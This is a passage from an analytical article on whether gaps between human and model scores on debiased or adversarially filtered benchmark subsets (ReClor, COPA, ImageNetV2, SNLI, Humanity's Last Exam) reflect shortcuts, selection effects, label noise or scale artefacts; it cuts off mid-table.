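In a later test, Kawabata and Sugawara (2023, *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*) collected three crowd workers' answers to each of 943 ReClor questions. The majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for the ten students.

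Much of this difference probably comes from who took the test. Kawabata and Sugawara recruited workers with a qualifying round of ten ReClor questions, and only those who got at least eight right could go on to the next stage. Majority voting also helps, because one person's slip doesn't count if the other two get the question right. If three people each have a probability p of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

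p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.63, the students' average, this is only 0.69, so voting alone can't explain the higher score. To reach 91.5%, each worker would need to be right about 82% of the time, which fits the qualifying round well. (People often make the same mistakes, so voting may have helped less than this.)

The questions differed as well. Kawabata and Sugawara started with 1,200 questions and dropped those for which they couldn't produce usable follow-up questions about the reasoning. The remaining questions may have been clearer than average.

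As on RACE, the human score depends heavily on who takes the test. The 91.5% score can't replace the students' scores in the comparison of EASY and HARD questions, because Kawabata and Sugawara used training questions and only the test questions have those labels.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that human baselines need more rigorous methods and better reporting before comparisons between people and AI can mean much. Yu and colleagues, for example, use just a couple of sentences to describe how they tested the students for the ReClor baseline.

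### COPA and ImageNet: people held steady

On COPA, the test of everyday cause and effect, BERT-large scored 83.9% on the 190 Easy items and 71.9% on the 310 Hard ones. RoBERTa-large scored 91.6% and 85.3%. Each score is an average over three training runs on the original COPA training set. Both drops were statistically significant but much smaller than the 35 to 49 points that the models in the ReClor table lost.

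RoBERTa-large's drop of 6.3 points may have little to do with shortcuts. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* gives scores for three older systems, which choose an option by how often its words appear near the premise's words in a large body of text. None was trained on COPA, so none could have learned which words tend to appear in its right answers. One, from 2017, scored 75.3% on Easy and 69.0% on Hard, also a drop of 6.3 points, but another scored nearly the same on both, at 65.8% and 65.2%. The Easy items may therefore be somewhat easier for reasons other than their cues, at least for systems that rely on word associations.

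The COPA researchers didn't test people on the Easy and Hard subsets. Crowd workers scored 100% on 100 original training items and 97% on 100 items from Balanced COPA, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25 by Fisher's exact test).

The workers' agreement fell more noticeably on Balanced COPA than their score did. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, dropped from 0.973 to 0.798. Majority voting kept most of this disagreement from affecting the score. Balanced COPA also contains the original items, so if the second sample included both kinds, the score on mirrored items alone could be a little lower than 97%.

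Still, the perfect score on the original items limits how much people could lose on the Hard subset. After 100 right answers out of 100, the workers' true error rate is probably below 3%. The Hard subset makes up 62% of the test. If the test items are like the training items, and every item the workers would get wrong is in the Hard subset, their error rate on it would be at most about 5%. BERT-large lost 12 points, clearly more than that. RoBERTa-large lost 6.3 points, only slightly more than that limit, so COPA gives little reason to think that RoBERTa-large and people responded differently to the split.

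The ImageNet study has much better data on people, but it didn't use a debiased subset. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original collection process as closely as they could. Models still scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. Shankar and colleagues asked whether people would also score lower.

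Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories is hard because 118 of the categories are dog breeds. Five of the researchers took the test themselves. To prepare, they practised on photographs from the original ImageNet, wrote a guide to easily confused categories, and got help from a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. They then labeled 1,000 photographs from each set over 28 days, and at least half of the five spent 36 hours or more on the task. They saw photographs from the two sets in random order, so tiredness and practice should have affected both scores about equally.

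Many photographs show several things, such as a desk with a screen and a coffee mug on it. ImageNet gives each photograph only one official label, so someone who answers "screen" may be marked wrong for a correct answer. To avoid this, the researchers reviewed the possible labels for each photograph and accepted any that fitted.

| Test-taker | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | −0.8 |
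| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | −0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | +0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | −0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | −0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | −8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | −5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 |

(Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores beside them.) FixRes, which had also trained on a billion Instagram images, scored higher than two of the five people on the original photographs but lower than all five on the new ones.

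With 1,000 photographs in each set, the standard error of each person's change is about 1 point. The people may have lost a point or nothing, but they almost certainly lost less than the models did. This is far stronger evidence that people's scores stayed about the same than the ReClor or COPA results provide.

People and models also had trouble with different kinds of photograph. All five people got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On inanimate objects, the people averaged 98.4% on the original set and 97.9% on the new one, while FixRes fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

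A weakness of the study is that the test-takers also helped decide which labels were acceptable. Three of them had reviewed labels for the test photographs months earlier and could have remembered some. But persons D and E had never seen the photographs before, and their scores changed about as little as the others'. The five were also unusually well prepared, and Shankar and colleagues leave open whether the scores of people with less training would change as little.

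Another possible problem is that photographs with several correct labels are more common in ImageNetV2. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the models' 11-to-14-point drop to this. But Shankar and colleagues had already accepted every correct label, and their models still lost about 5 to 8 points. Multiple labels therefore explain some of the original drop, but probably not all of it.

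### SNLI: people's scores fell too

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, three times with AFLite, using a stronger adversary model each time. Scores fell for both people and models.

| Test-taker | Full SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
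| BERT-large | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, second sentence only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

RoBERTa-large started 4.5 points ahead of people and ended 15.2 points behind. It lost 30.0 points under the strictest filter, and people lost 10.3.

The ReClor models were the same on both versions, but Le Bras and colleagues trained a new copy of each model on every filtered training set. The most strictly filtered set had only 92,000 of the original 550,000 items. To measure the effect of the smaller size, they also trained RoBERTa-large on 92,000 items chosen at random. It scored 88.3%, so the smaller training set can account for roughly 4 of the 30 points.

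The human scores need more careful interpretation because no one took a new test. Le Bras and colleagues explain in a footnote that they calculated the scores from the five labels crowd workers gave each pair when SNLI was created. Filtering changed only which pairs were included in the average.

SNLI's official answer for a pair is the label that at least three of those five workers chose, so the workers were scored partly against their own labels. If the human score is the share of labels that match the official answer, it can't fall below 60% on any pair, however confusing, while a model can get every pair wrong. This makes people look steadier than they might in a new test with an independent answer key.

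The same method can also make people look worse than they are. On average, about 4.4 of the five labels matched the official answer on the full dataset, and about 3.9 did on the strictest subset. Some mismatches must be careless mistakes, but others are reasonable disagreements. For example, AFLite kept a pair whose first sentence is "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and whose second is "A man giving a speech". The official answer is "neutral", but someone who answers "entailment" because speaking at a podium normally means giving a speech hasn't obviously misunderstood anything.

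This also explains how RoBERTa-large could beat people on the full dataset. A model that learns to predict the answer most workers would give can score higher than the average worker without understanding the sentences any better.

The fall in the human score from 88.1% to 77.8% shows that workers agreed less about the pairs AFLite kept, but not how often a careful person would get those pairs wrong. Still, the human score dropped with every stronger adversary, so AFLite was evidently removing pairs that people agreed on as well as pairs that models could predict. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filtered set is somewhat harder for people, and suggest taking into account, in future methods, whether human performance stays the same after filtering.

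## How much of the models' drop comes from how the subset was chosen?

Suppose a teacher removes every exam question a pupil got right and gives the pupil the rest again. The pupil will do badly, but the low score wouldn't be evidence of cheating on the removed questions.

The same objection applies to debiased subsets. Researchers made them by removing items that models got right, so models were bound to do worse on the remaining items, whether or not they relied on shortcuts. The researchers didn't choose which items to remove by whether people got them right, so there was less reason to expect people's scores to fall.

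### A 48-point drop without shortcuts

Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option items and no shortcuts. A model has learned to do 500 of them and gets each one right 90% of the time. It guesses on the other 500 and gets 25% right, so its overall score is 57.5%.

Now run the model four times and remove the items it gets right every time. If the runs are independent, this removes 0.9⁴ × 500 ≈ 328 of the items it can do and 0.25⁴ × 500 ≈ 2 of the items it guesses on. In a fifth run, its expected scores are

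removed items: (328 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.25) / 330 ≈ 90%

remaining items: (172 × 0.9 + 498 × 0.25) / 670 ≈ 42%

The drop is 48 points, which is more than the 35.5 points RoBERTa-large lost between ReClor's EASY and HARD parts. A big drop is therefore no proof of shortcuts. (Scoring the model on the original four runs would make things look even worse, at 100% and 37%, because those runs decided which items to remove.)

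The model is as good as it ever was at both kinds of item. The items it guesses on have simply gone from half of the test to about three quarters. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023), make this point by writing the average score as a weighted sum:

overall accuracy = Σₕ (share of items with difficulty h) × (accuracy on items with difficulty h)

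An item's difficulty is measured by how often a collection of older models gets it wrong. In one example, a small image classifier scored 77% on an ordinary set of pictures and 69% after more of the difficult ones were added to both its training and test data. The second version was better at difficult pictures because it had trained on more of them, but its average score was lower because the test also contained more of them.

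Mehrbakhsh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at each level of difficulty, and they show that reweighting the levels can recover the original average. Reweighting only works if the difficult items in the new test are typical of those in the old one. A filter that favors an unusual kind of item, such as items with a wrong answer key, breaks that condition.

### Similar models lose the most

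The 48-point drop is for the model that did the filtering. Another test-taker's drop depends on how many of the same items both find easy. Suppose the second test-taker also answers 500 items with 90% accuracy and guesses on the rest, but its 500 only partly overlap with the filter model's.

| Share of the filter model's 500 items that the test-taker can also do | Removed items | Remaining items | Change |
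|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 42% | −48 |
| 75% | 74% | 50% | −24 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0 |
| 25% | 41% | 65% | +24 |

All four test-takers score 57.5% on the full test. If a test-taker's strengths were unrelated to the filter model's, we would expect an overlap of 50%, and removing the items would not change its score. A test-taker with less overlap scores higher on the supposedly hard part than on the full test.

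The size of the selection effect depends on what the filter model could do and how closely the tested models resemble it. ReClor's options-only filter and AFLite, which repeatedly removes the most predictable items, differ a lot in what their filter models could do.

### ReClor: 25% is the wrong floor

The models that sorted ReClor's questions never received the passage. This rules out the explanation in the example above, where the model had properly learned to answer the items that were removed.

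Selection still matters because it changes what a model can score on HARD without reading the passage. For example, a filter might use only the rule "take the longest option", which is right on 30% of the questions. Those questions would go into EASY and the other 70% into HARD. The longest option is wrong on every HARD question, so a model that follows the rule would score 0% there, far worse than random guessing. The effect on ReClor is much milder because real models combine many weak cues, and not all in the same way.

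Yu and colleagues tested three large models on HARD, giving them different parts of each question. The last column shows results for models first trained on RACE, the reading test from Chinese schools.

| Score on HARD | Options only | Question and options | Complete item | Complete item, after RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 21.3% | 20.4% | 32.3% | 39.3% |
| XLNet-large | 24.6% | 23.6% | 40.5% | 50.4% |
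| RoBERTa-large | 22.5% | 25.2% | 40.0% | 54.3% |

Without the passage, the scores run from about 20% to 25%. The standard error for guessing on 560 questions is 1.8 points, so only BERT-large is clearly below chance, and none of the six scores is meaningfully above it. The same models got 66% to 70% of the EASY questions right from the options alone, even though Yu and colleagues had used smaller versions of them to sort the questions.

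A score of 40% with the passage therefore looks better than it would against a floor of 25%. RoBERTa-large gained 17.5 points over its own options-only score, more than six times the standard error of the difference, and BERT-large gained 11, so both models must have used something in the passage. They may have used a shortcut rather than logical reasoning, since a shortcut can depend partly on a word in the passage, like "camera" in SNLI. GPT and GPT-2 stayed close to 25% on HARD even with the complete item, so there is little sign that the passage helped them.

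The options-only scores also make it possible to check whether the passages in HARD were harder for the models to use. One way is to take the questions a model misses without the passage and work out what share of them it gains when it has the passage:

gain = (complete item − options only) / (100% − options only)

For RoBERTa-large, this is 6.0 / 30.5 ≈ 20% on EASY and 17.5 / 77.5 ≈ 23% on HARD. It is 9% and 14% for BERT-large, and 28% and 21% for XLNet-large. The three models average 19% on both parts.

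So the passage helped about as much on HARD as on EASY, once the different starting points are taken into account. Nearly all of the drop was already there when the models had only the options. (These are net gains. The passage probably also turned some right answers into wrong ones.)

FastText, an older, simple classifier based on words, was not used to sort the questions and isn't closely related to any model that was. It still fell from 40.2% on EASY to 23.4% on HARD, so more than one family of models can pick up the cues. A Bi-LSTM, an older type of neural network, learned almost nothing from ReClor and scored 26.4% on EASY and 27.5% on HARD. The split lowers the scores of models that have picked up the cues, which the Bi-LSTM had not.

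### AFLite with 18 different adversaries

The selection objection applies much more strongly to AFLite, because its adversary model receives the complete item and may have solved it properly. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides the most thorough test.

They used 18 models, from a tiny one with very little pretraining to versions of DeBERTa with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model served as both an adversary and a test-taker, giving 324 pairings per dataset. The four datasets were SNLI, MNLI (a similar set of sentence pairs from many kinds of writing), and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

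The original AFLite filters training and test items together. Phang and colleagues wanted to change only the test, so they trained the simple classifiers on training items alone and then removed every test item that at least 75% of the classifiers predicted correctly. They scored models trained on the full, unfiltered training set. This avoids a complication in the SNLI results of Le Bras and colleagues, who retrained each model on a much smaller filtered set. Phang and colleagues averaged their results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

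Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% (chance is about 33%). SNLI scores fell to a similar level. On the two commonsense tests, most models stayed far above chance even under the strongest filters, possibly because the adversaries were worse at these tests and so removed fewer of the easy items.

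The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary, especially on MNLI and SNLI when the adversary was strong. The filtered tests could be unfair to some models, or the changes could be noise, since the models' scores were all within about ten points of each other and a few items could move a model several places. On the commonsense tests, better models still tended to score higher, although the exact order varied.

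Noise can't easily explain the changes in the adversaries' own rankings. When a pretrained model took a test that had been filtered with that same model, it usually fell several places and never rose. The few models that kept their rank were mostly the weakest, which could fall no further. This pattern is expected from the overlap table, because no test-taker shares more of the filter model's strengths than another copy of the same pretrained model.

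The weakest models showed the opposite pattern on three of the four datasets, doing slightly better as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules, so a weak adversary leaves behind the items where those rules fail. A strong adversary can solve many of these items and removes them.

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests that people had written to fool a particular model. Crowd workers wrote the sentence pairs in ANLI to make a model fail, and could see whether it had got each one right. RoBERTa-large was the target in the second and third rounds, and it later scored well below chance on both. Most other models scored around chance, though the largest DeBERTa models did better. Phang and colleagues are more cautious about this result because there are few such datasets.

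They advise testing a wide range of models on a filtered dataset and not judging its difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it. By that standard, RoBERTa-large's 62.6% on the subset filtered with its own features is the least reliable number in the SNLI comparison. Its 71.4% on the subset filtered with BERT is a fairer guide to difficulty, though part of the difference is also due to the BERT filter being milder.

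### Wrong and disputed labels

AFLite also disproportionately keeps items that people disagree about. Five crowd workers labeled each SNLI and MNLI test item, and Phang and colleagues calculated how often their labels matched the official one. On the full MNLI set, 88.5% of the labels matched. The figure fell to 87.2% under the weakest adversary and 73.2% under the strongest. On SNLI, it fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. Among the items that AFLite removed in its first round, agreement was about 90% regardless of the adversary.

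Plainly wrong labels show the reason most clearly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentence pairs have the wrong official label, and a model gives the true answer 90% of the time, with its mistakes split evenly between the other two labels. Researchers then remove every pair on which the model's answer matches the official label.

Of the 950 correctly labeled pairs, the filter removes 855 and keeps 95. It removes a mislabeled pair only if the model gives the same wrong answer as the official label, which happens 5% of the time, so about 48 of the 50 stay. This raises the share of wrong labels from 5% of the test to a third. A person who never makes a mistake would score 95% on the full test and 67% on the filtered one.

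Label noise can therefore lower both human and model scores on a filtered subset. It probably contributed to the fall in human scores on filtered SNLI, although Phang and colleagues can't say how many of the disputed items are mislabeled, how many are ambiguous, and how many are just hard enough for a careless person to get wrong.

Disputed labels could also account for much more of the models' drop than the human scores suggest. The official SNLI label needs three votes out of five, so a disputed pair can take at most 40 points off the human score for that pair, but all 100 off a model's. In Le Bras and colleagues' results, the human score fell by 10.3 points under the RoBERTa filter. If all of this came from three-vote pairs replacing unanimous ones, the share of three-vote pairs must have risen by about 26 percentage points. A model that got all the unanimous pairs right and all the three-vote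 pairs wrong would then lose 26 points, close to the 30 that RoBERTa-large lost. This is an extreme case, but the human scores alone don't rule it out.

Phang and colleagues would keep the disputed items but score them differently. Researchers could collect more labels for each item and test whether a model predicts how people's answers split, for example 60% "neutral" and 40% "entailment".

### Evidence that the filters removed real shortcuts

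The drop can't come only from testing a model on its own failures, because strong models also score lower on subsets filtered with weaker models. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with the much weaker ESIM, RoBERTa-large still lost almost 14 points.

But this reply isn't very strong, because ESIM and RoBERTa-large probably both do well on short, simple sentence pairs. Removing the pairs ESIM gets right would then lower RoBERTa-large's score even if SNLI had no shortcuts. In the overlap table, a completely different model still loses 24 points if it shares three quarters of the filter model's strengths.

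Training a model on the filtered data is a better way to check whether AFLite removes shortcuts or only easy items. If it removes shortcuts, the model should rely on them less and do better on outside tests where they don't work. There is no particular reason to expect that improvement if AFLite only removes easy items.

Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on all 550,000 SNLI training pairs, on 182,000 pairs that AFLite kept, and on 182,000 pairs chosen at random. They tested all three versions on other datasets without further training.

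| Outside test | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | AFLite's 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, unbroken run of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, complete clause | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress test, noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

HANS targets the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever the second sentence repeats words from the first. In one kind of item, the second sentence uses the same words in a different order. For example, "The nurse thanked the singer" doesn't entail "The singer thanked the nurse". In another kind, the repeated words appear in a row in the first sentence, but "The nurse behind the singer laughed" doesn't entail "The singer laughed". In the third kind, the repeated words form a clause of their own, but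 "If the nurse laughed, the singer left" doesn't entail "The nurse laughed".

The model trained on AFLite's selection did much better on HANS than the one trained on the full data, despite having a third as many examples. Repeated words are a known cue in SNLI, so this is good evidence that AFLite removed many pairs that taught the shortcut. The shortcut remained, since the model still failed most of the items in two of the three groups. The clause result varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

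Elsewhere, the differences were small. The filtered version beat the full one in seven of the ten categories in the HANS, diagnostic and stress tests, and lost in the other three by at most 2.7 points. The random selection did best on world knowledge.

Le Bras and colleagues also trained the models further on ANLI before testing them on it. Training first on the filtered data instead of the full data raised the scores from 58.5% to 65.1% in ANLI's first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third.

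The results for images were weaker, with filtering slightly better than random selection but much worse than using all the data. EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, scored 20.6% on a set of unusually difficult photographs after training on all of ImageNet. It scored 10.4% after training on the 40% that AFLite kept and 8.5% after training on a random 40%.

These experiments show that AFLite removed some real shortcuts from SNLI, but not how much of the 30-point drop came from shortcuts and how much from selection. The 182,000 pairs also came from a milder filter than the one that produced the drop, which kept only 92,000. The extra pairs that the stricter filter removed may have been easy for reasons other than shortcuts.

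### Humanity's Last Exam

Screening test questions against models is still common. A well-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions on subjects from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer.

Before submitting a question, writers had to try it on the leading models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could qualify even if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. If a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organizers encouraged the writer to modify the question, for instance by changing the number of options.

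The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed went on to human reviewers. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores at launch were "partially by design". The screening models would have scored zero on the short-answer questions if they always gave the same answers, but their answers vary from run to run, so they scored slightly above zero.

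| Model | Used for screening? | Score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% (text questions only) |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4% (text questions only) |

The models that had no part in the screening didn't do much better. Grok 2 scored about the same as GPT-4o, and only o3-mini stood out. In the overlap table's terms, the models of that generation seem to have had very similar strengths, so removing the items some of them could solve left few that the others could solve.

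Scores have risen sharply since January 2025, when o1 had the best result on the full set, 8.0%. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a February paper on comparing human and model reasoning, reports a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard. A web summary of Anthropic's own tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Claude Mythos Preview 64.7% with tools such as web search and running code. Its successors probably score higher, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in reasoning, coding and vision.

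Some of the rise comes from the tools, which the models didn't have at launch. Without them, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8%, about 8 points less. Another few points may come from the newer models not having been used for screening. But Grok 2 wasn't used for screening either, and it scored 3.0%, so most of the 57-point rise from o1 to Claude Mythos Preview must have other causes. The obvious one is that the models got much better at answering the questions.

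Disputed answers may account for part of the 35% that Claude Mythos Preview still got wrong. Reviewers didn't have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. A screen that keeps only the questions models get "wrong" also keeps questions whose answer key is wrong, as in the sentence-pair example. After several rounds of corrections, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If the experts were right every time, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

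## Does the gap show that people and models find different things difficult?

The argument that it does goes like this:

1. Models score much lower on the debiased subset than on the biased one, but people don't.
2. So the debiased items are harder than the biased ones for models, but not for people.
3. So people and models rank the items differently from easiest to hardest.
4. So people and models differ in what they find difficult about the task.

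The conclusion may well be true, but scores on two subsets can't establish it. Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, and step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 if models can answer some items without doing the task.

There are three main explanations for the gap. People and models may differ in which items they find harder. They may find the same items harder, except that models have another way to get some of the answers. Or the gap may come from how researchers selected the items, together with noise.

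### Could it be a ceiling effect?

Step 1 is too strong for SNLI, where people's scores also fell after filtering. It is safer to say that people lost much less than models did, but the two drops are hard to compare because the same number of points can mean a very different change in the error rate. Going from 98% to 96% doubles the number of mistakes, while going from 52% to 50% hardly changes it. There is also a ceiling effect: if people score close to 100% on a test, their scores will fall by only a few points when the items get somewhat harder.

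*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, so whether there is an interaction depends on whether the scale is speed or travel time.

A common way to allow for this with test scores is to convert them to log-odds:

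log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the share of right answers. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. The scale stretches out near 0% and 100%, where a point means more.

| Test | Test-taker | Accuracy | Log-odds | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, full → filtered | People | 88.1% → 77.8% | 2.00 → 1.25 | −0.75 |
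| SNLI, full → filtered | RoBERTa-large | 92.6% → 62.6% | 2.53 → 0.52 | −2.01 |
| ReClor, EASY → HARD | Students | 57.1% → 67.2% | 0.29 → 0.72 | +0.43 |
| ReClor, EASY → HARD | RoBERTa-large | 75.5% → 40.0% | 1.13 → −0.41 | −1.53 |
| COPA, Easy → Hard | BERT-large | 83.9% → 71.9% | 1.65 → 0.94 | −0.71 |
| COPA, Easy → Hard | RoBERTa-large | 91.6% → 85.3% | 2.39 → 1.76 | −0.63 |

The scale can matter a lot. On COPA, BERT-large lost almost twice as many points as RoBERTa-large, but the two drops are nearly the same in log-odds. On SNLI and ReClor, the difference between people and RoBERTa-large is still large in log-odds.

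A scale other than log-odds might shrink the difference further. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that an interaction can be removed this way if one group is ahead on both subsets and both groups do worse on the same subset. Some rescaling that keeps the scores in order will then make the two drops equal. This is impossible if each group leads on one subset, because equal drops would require the same group to lead on both. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* gives a similar warning about interactions on scales with a floor or a ceiling.

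The lead changes hands on both tests. RoBERTa-large started ahead of people on SNLI and ended behind. It did the same on ReClor, where its lead on EASY was about 2.3 times the standard error and its deficit on HARD about 4.2 times. A ceiling effect therefore can't explain either gap. (The ImageNet result is less clear in this respect. The FixRes model began only 0.3 points ahead of the average person, which is too small a lead to count.)

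### One scale for everyone

Item response theory, which test-makers use to analyze exams, separates how good a test-taker is from how hard a question is. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability of a right answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. The log-odds of a right answer are θ − b, so the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

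Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so a program estimates them together from a record of who got which items right. In *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017) used about 1,000 crowd workers' answers to 180 SNLI pairs. Their model has two more parameters, one for guessing and one for how sharply an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The inference from "a little girl eating a sucker" to "a child eating candy" was very easy, with a difficulty of −2.74. A pair about people watching a tournament in a stadium and people sitting outside on the grass had a difficulty of 0.51. The official answer is contradiction, but both sentences could be true, since some stadiums have lawn seating.

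In the Rasch model, the more able test-taker is more likely to answer any given item correctly. So if students and RoBERTa-large each had a single ability, and each ReClor question were as difficult for one as for the other, the more able of the two would score higher on both EASY and HARD. RoBERTa-large scored higher than the students on EASY but lower on HARD. The gap therefore rules out one simple account, in which people and models differ only in ability.

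The students' average scores could hide a larger difference in difficulty between EASY and HARD, because the students didn't all have the same ability. Suppose half of them could answer nearly every question and the other half were nearly always guessing. The able half would still get nearly all the HARD questions right, and the guessers couldn't do much worse than they did on EASY. Even if the step from EASY to HARD were as big for the students as for RoBERTa-large, their average would fall only from about 64% to 61%, which is within sampling error of what Yu and colleagues found. Such an extreme split seems unlikely among graduate students, but an average of 63% doesn't rule it out.

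Models can have the opposite problem. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) is about using language models instead of students to try out exam questions. It warns that difficulty estimates are unreliable, especially for easy items, when the simulated group varies too little in ability. It also distinguishes ranking the items correctly from estimating their actual difficulties correctly. In one case it discusses, the typical error in difficulty was 1.90 units, on items whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2.

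The difficulty b also depends on the group that supplied the answers. Lalor and colleagues estimated it from people's answers and then checked whether it predicted the mistakes of three neural networks. It generally did, although the method did not guarantee this. The exceptions were in a second task, judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, where two of the networks became less likely to get the hardest reviews right as they trained on more data.

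### Comparing test-takers of equal ability

An item has differential item functioning, or DIF, if equally able people from two groups have different chances of getting it right. Test-makers look for DIF to find unfair questions. For example, a mathematics question in complicated English may be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are just as good at mathematics.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied the idea to students and chatbots. For each item, they fitted

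log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the test-taker's score on all the other items, which serves as a proxy for ability. G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, students and chatbots of equal ability are equally likely to answer the item correctly. A nonzero β₂ means one group has an advantage, and a nonzero β₃ means the advantage changes with ability.

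One of their tests was a chemistry exam with 22 multiple-choice questions, which 931 high school students had taken. The researchers gave it 20 times to each of six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The average scores were similar, at 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but the scores on some questions were very different. On question 15, students scored 78% and chatbots 37%. On question 16, students scored 43% and chatbots 92%.

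Question 15 requires the solver to notice that gas volumes measured "under the same conditions" allow a proportional calculation. Question 16 requires tracking the concentration of a solution through several steps. Although both questions are on the same test, the one that was harder for people was the easier one for models.

The method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions, four in the chatbots' favor and six in the students'. It also flagged 10 of the 40 questions in the quantitative part of a university entrance exam. To check how often this could happen by chance, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and ran the analysis 50 times on each test. In these runs, the method flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged three questions that were poor measures of overall ability, including one of the original ten.

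DIF is much better evidence than a gap between subset averages, but it doesn't explain why an item favors one group. A shortcut that only models use will produce DIF, and so will a real difference in skills. Even a change of language can produce it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' performance on the same questions in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the tested items showed significant DIF relative to English, although translation leaves the mathematics unchanged.

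Another problem with using DIF on ReClor would be that it measures ability by the score on the other items, and 44% of the test items are in EASY. A model that got many of its points from shortcuts would count as equal in ability to a student who got the same score by reasoning. The analysis would then show EASY items favoring the model and HARD items favoring the student, but not which subset gave the fairer comparison.

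### Opposite averages from the same ranking

Step 3 of the argument doesn't follow. HARD can be harder than EASY on average for RoBERTa-large but not for the students, even if both rank the individual questions by difficulty in the same order, because an average doesn't determine a ranking.

The table below splits EASY into two invented groups and keeps HARD as one group. All items in a row have the same chance of being answered correctly.

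| Items | Number | Students | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of EASY | 286 | 70.0% | 97.3% |
| HARD | 560 | 67.2% | 40.0% |
| Rest of EASY | 154 | 33.1% | 35.0% |

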